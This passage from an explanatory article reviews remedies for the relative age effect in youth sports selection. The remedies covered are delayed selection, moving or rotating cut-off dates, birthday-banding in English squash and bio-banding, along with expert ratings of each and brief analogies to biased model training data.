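Another option is to select children later. Kelly and colleagues calculate that the oldest child in an under-5 group may have lived 20% longer than the youngest, compared with at most 6.6% in an under-15 group. The Belgian association has tried a related approach with its "Future Teams", national youth teams that keep late developers in the talent pathway while they catch up. Other associations, including the Dutch, have copied the idea.

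Delaying selection may not help much if the children's experiences have already diverged. An expert consulted in the Dutch project pointed out that a club selecting at fifteen still chooses from a group that earlier selection has skewed. Sweeney, de la Rubia and colleagues (2024), in *Looking beyond relative age to understand relative advantage and disadvantage*, warn that if good coaching isn't widely available before selection, delay may favour children who found it elsewhere. An academy would therefore have to delay both the final decision and the separation of children into well-coached and poorly coached groups.

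This resembles waiting for a better label, although a later rating still includes the effects of any extra coaching that older children have received.

### Moving or rotating the cut-off date

Moving the cut-off date changes which children are the oldest in their group, but every group still has an oldest and a youngest. In 2015, the United States Soccer Federation decided to move its cut-off from 1 August to 1 January. Kelly and colleagues report that the change only shifted the advantage to other children, and that people at various levels of the sport viewed the results negatively.

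In the example cohort, this change would cut a September-born child's age bonus from 0.375 to −0.125 and raise a January-born child's from 0.125 to 0.375. The coaches would still miss 83 of the 400 most able children.

More recent evidence suggests the skew persists in American football. *Relative age effect across the talent identification process* examined 3,364 girls in the American talent system in the 2021–22 season. Sweeney, de la Rubia and colleagues cite research on this system in which only 14% of selected players were born in Q4.

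American youth soccer planned to change its cut-off date again for 2026, which offers a further test of whether the grouping rule causes the skew. If it does, the favoured birth months should change first in the youngest age groups, because many older players will have gone through selection under the previous date.

The argument for choosing a football cut-off date that differs from the school one is stronger. If both dates are the same, the youngest children in a class are also the youngest in their football team. With different dates, a child could be among the youngest at school and among the oldest in football. This would spread the advantages of being older more widely, but it wouldn't make coaches better at recognising talent.

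One proposal is a rotating cut-off date, which moves forward by three months every season. The oldest quarter then joins the age group above and becomes its youngest quarter. Over four seasons, every child spends one season in each quarter.

With a rotating cutoff date, a child in the example cohort would have an age bonus of 0.375, −0.375, −0.125 and 0.125 in successive seasons, or the same cycle from a different starting point. The bonuses add up to zero, so the child's average score over four seasons would equal his ability, provided that the bonus doesn't shrink with age. Coaches who used this average would choose 100 children from each quarter. But if they made a permanent choice after the first season, they would still miss 83 of the 400 most able children, and rotation would only change which birthdays were disadvantaged in each year's intake.

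Varying the cut-off date between years corresponds to varying an artifact so that a model doesn't learn to associate it with success. January birthdays would have no lasting advantage across several intakes, so a model trained on those selections wouldn't learn to favor them. It could still use sprint times or height to favor the older children in each intake, because coaches would still prefer them.

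Narrower age bands reduce the age difference directly. If the academy in the example used two six-month bands with 200 places each, it would choose 122, 78, 122 and 78 children from the four birth quarters, the same numbers as with a 50% quota for each half of the year. One expert in the Dutch project also said that shorter bands would move the advantage to the first and third quarters. The remaining gap would be smaller, but the academy would have to run twice as many groups.

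### Birthday-banding in English squash

England Squash moves players to the next age group on their birthdays, a policy called *birthday-banding*. In *"Birthday-Banding" as a Strategy to Moderate the Relative Age Effect*, Kelly, Jackson and colleagues (2020) counted how many of 328 players were born in each quarter of the year, about seven years after the policy began. They started the year on 1 September, the English school cut-off.

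| Squads | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 57 | 65 | 70 | 58 |
| Junior national | 7 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Academy and senior | 5 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

None of the three groups had a birth-date distribution that differed significantly from that of national births. The regional squads are the most informative because they had 250 players with an average age of about 14. If these squads had been as skewed as Canadian junior hockey, about 100 of their players would have been born in Q1. The other squads are too small to rule out a moderate skew. The senior players, who were about 30 on average, would mostly have been adults when the policy began, so their birth dates provide little evidence of its effects.

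England Squash's result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the policy works, because there are no figures from before the policy and no comparison group. Squash may never have had a skew, although other racket sports do. The study cites research on German junior tennis in which 65% of regional players and 70% of national players were born in the first half of the year.

The effectiveness of birthday-banding also depends on when selectors choose players. Suppose a squash academy held trials only in June. A player about to turn 14 in July would be among the oldest in the under-14 group, while one who had turned 13 in May would be among the youngest. The trial date would act as a hidden cut-off and favour July birthdays every year. England Squash avoids this by recruiting continuously.

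Sweeney and colleagues consider birthday-banding a cheap option for individual sports, but warn that some children may not be ready to move up on their birthdays. In team sports, squads would also keep losing and gaining players during the season. As a training step, birthday-banding resembles a rotating cut-off, except that each child's advantage varies within the year. A model would benefit only if its data came from the whole year rather than one annual trial.

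### Bio-banding and adjusted birth dates

*Bio-banding* groups children by biological maturity, usually by the percentage of their predicted adult height they have reached. Kelly and colleagues say in a 2025 editorial that it can reduce maturity-related biases but is not a remedy for the relative age effect.

Suppose a January-born boy who matures late and a December-born boy who matures early have both reached 88% of their adult height. Bio-banding puts them in the same group, where neither has a large advantage in physical development. But the January-born boy is still eleven months older and may have had almost a year's more practice. Differences in the timing of puberty can't explain the skew among seven-year-olds, who haven't reached it, so bio-banding can't remove that skew.

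Bio-banding might make selection harder for some late-born players. The late-born handball players whom Thieschäfer and colleagues studied tended to have matured early. Such players could lose that advantage if bio-banding grouped them with older ones, though the study did not test this.

Maturity is also hard to measure. Bchini, Dergaa and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Biological Maturity into Fitness Assessment and Physical Activity Interventions*, report that common formulas for estimating how far a child is from the growth spurt are typically off by about a year in either direction. Different methods can also put the same child in different categories. X-rays of the hand and wrist are more accurate, but they cost more and expose children to radiation.

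Helsen and colleagues tested a compromise between age and growth on Belgian youth footballers. Their method finds the age at which a boy's height would be average, then places him midway between that age and his real one. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a nine-year-old Dutch boy who is 131 cm tall, which is average for a boy of seven years and ten months. The midpoint is eight years and five months, so he moves from the under-10s to the under-9s.

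Before the regrouping, most of the players were born in Q1. Kelly and colleagues report that, afterwards, the groups had almost equal shares from each birth quarter. But the method moved boys who were already playing and couldn't bring back late-born boys whom coaches had rejected, so the even shares don't mean that the intake became fairer. Nobody has tested the method in competition, and it could group children more than three years apart in age.

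Both approaches resemble correcting a feature, but bio-banding corrects for maturity and leaves the effect of relative age in place. A model trained on choices from bio-banded matches might reduce the advantage of early developers but still give higher scores to children with more months of practice.

### Fifteen experts' opinions

With so few tests available, Kelly and colleagues asked experts to rate all 13 kinds of remedy. They invited 25 researchers and 15 people working in youth football, and 15 of the 40 took part. The panel first rated how well each remedy would work and then how feasible it would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. Twelve of the 15 completed the second round.

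| Remedy | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing players' relative ages | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Grouping by age and growth together | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Rotating the cut-off date | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Quotas | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Delayed selection | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Raising awareness | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Corrective adjustment | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Moving the cut-off date | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

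The experts rated rotating the cutoff date highest for effectiveness and showing relative ages highest overall. These ratings are opinions about football, and most of the experts had no trial to base them on. Corrective adjustment, for example, came near the bottom overall despite its results in sprinting, partly because the experts didn't see how to apply it to a team sport.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Kelly and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values ranged from −0.07 to 0.39, and at least 80% of the experts agreed on only 12 of the 260 statements they rated. The differences between the leading remedies are therefore too small to rank them, although the low rating for moving the date fits the American experience.

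Kelly and colleagues suggest combining remedies that work in different ways. This could help if each removes a different part of the bias, but two remedies can correct for the same part twice. In the example cohort, if numbered shirts lead scouts to remove the whole age bonus from their ratings and the academy then subtracts the bonus again, it will choose 44 children from Q1 and 169 from Q4. The academy should therefore introduce one remedy at a time and repeat the audit by birth quarter before adding another.
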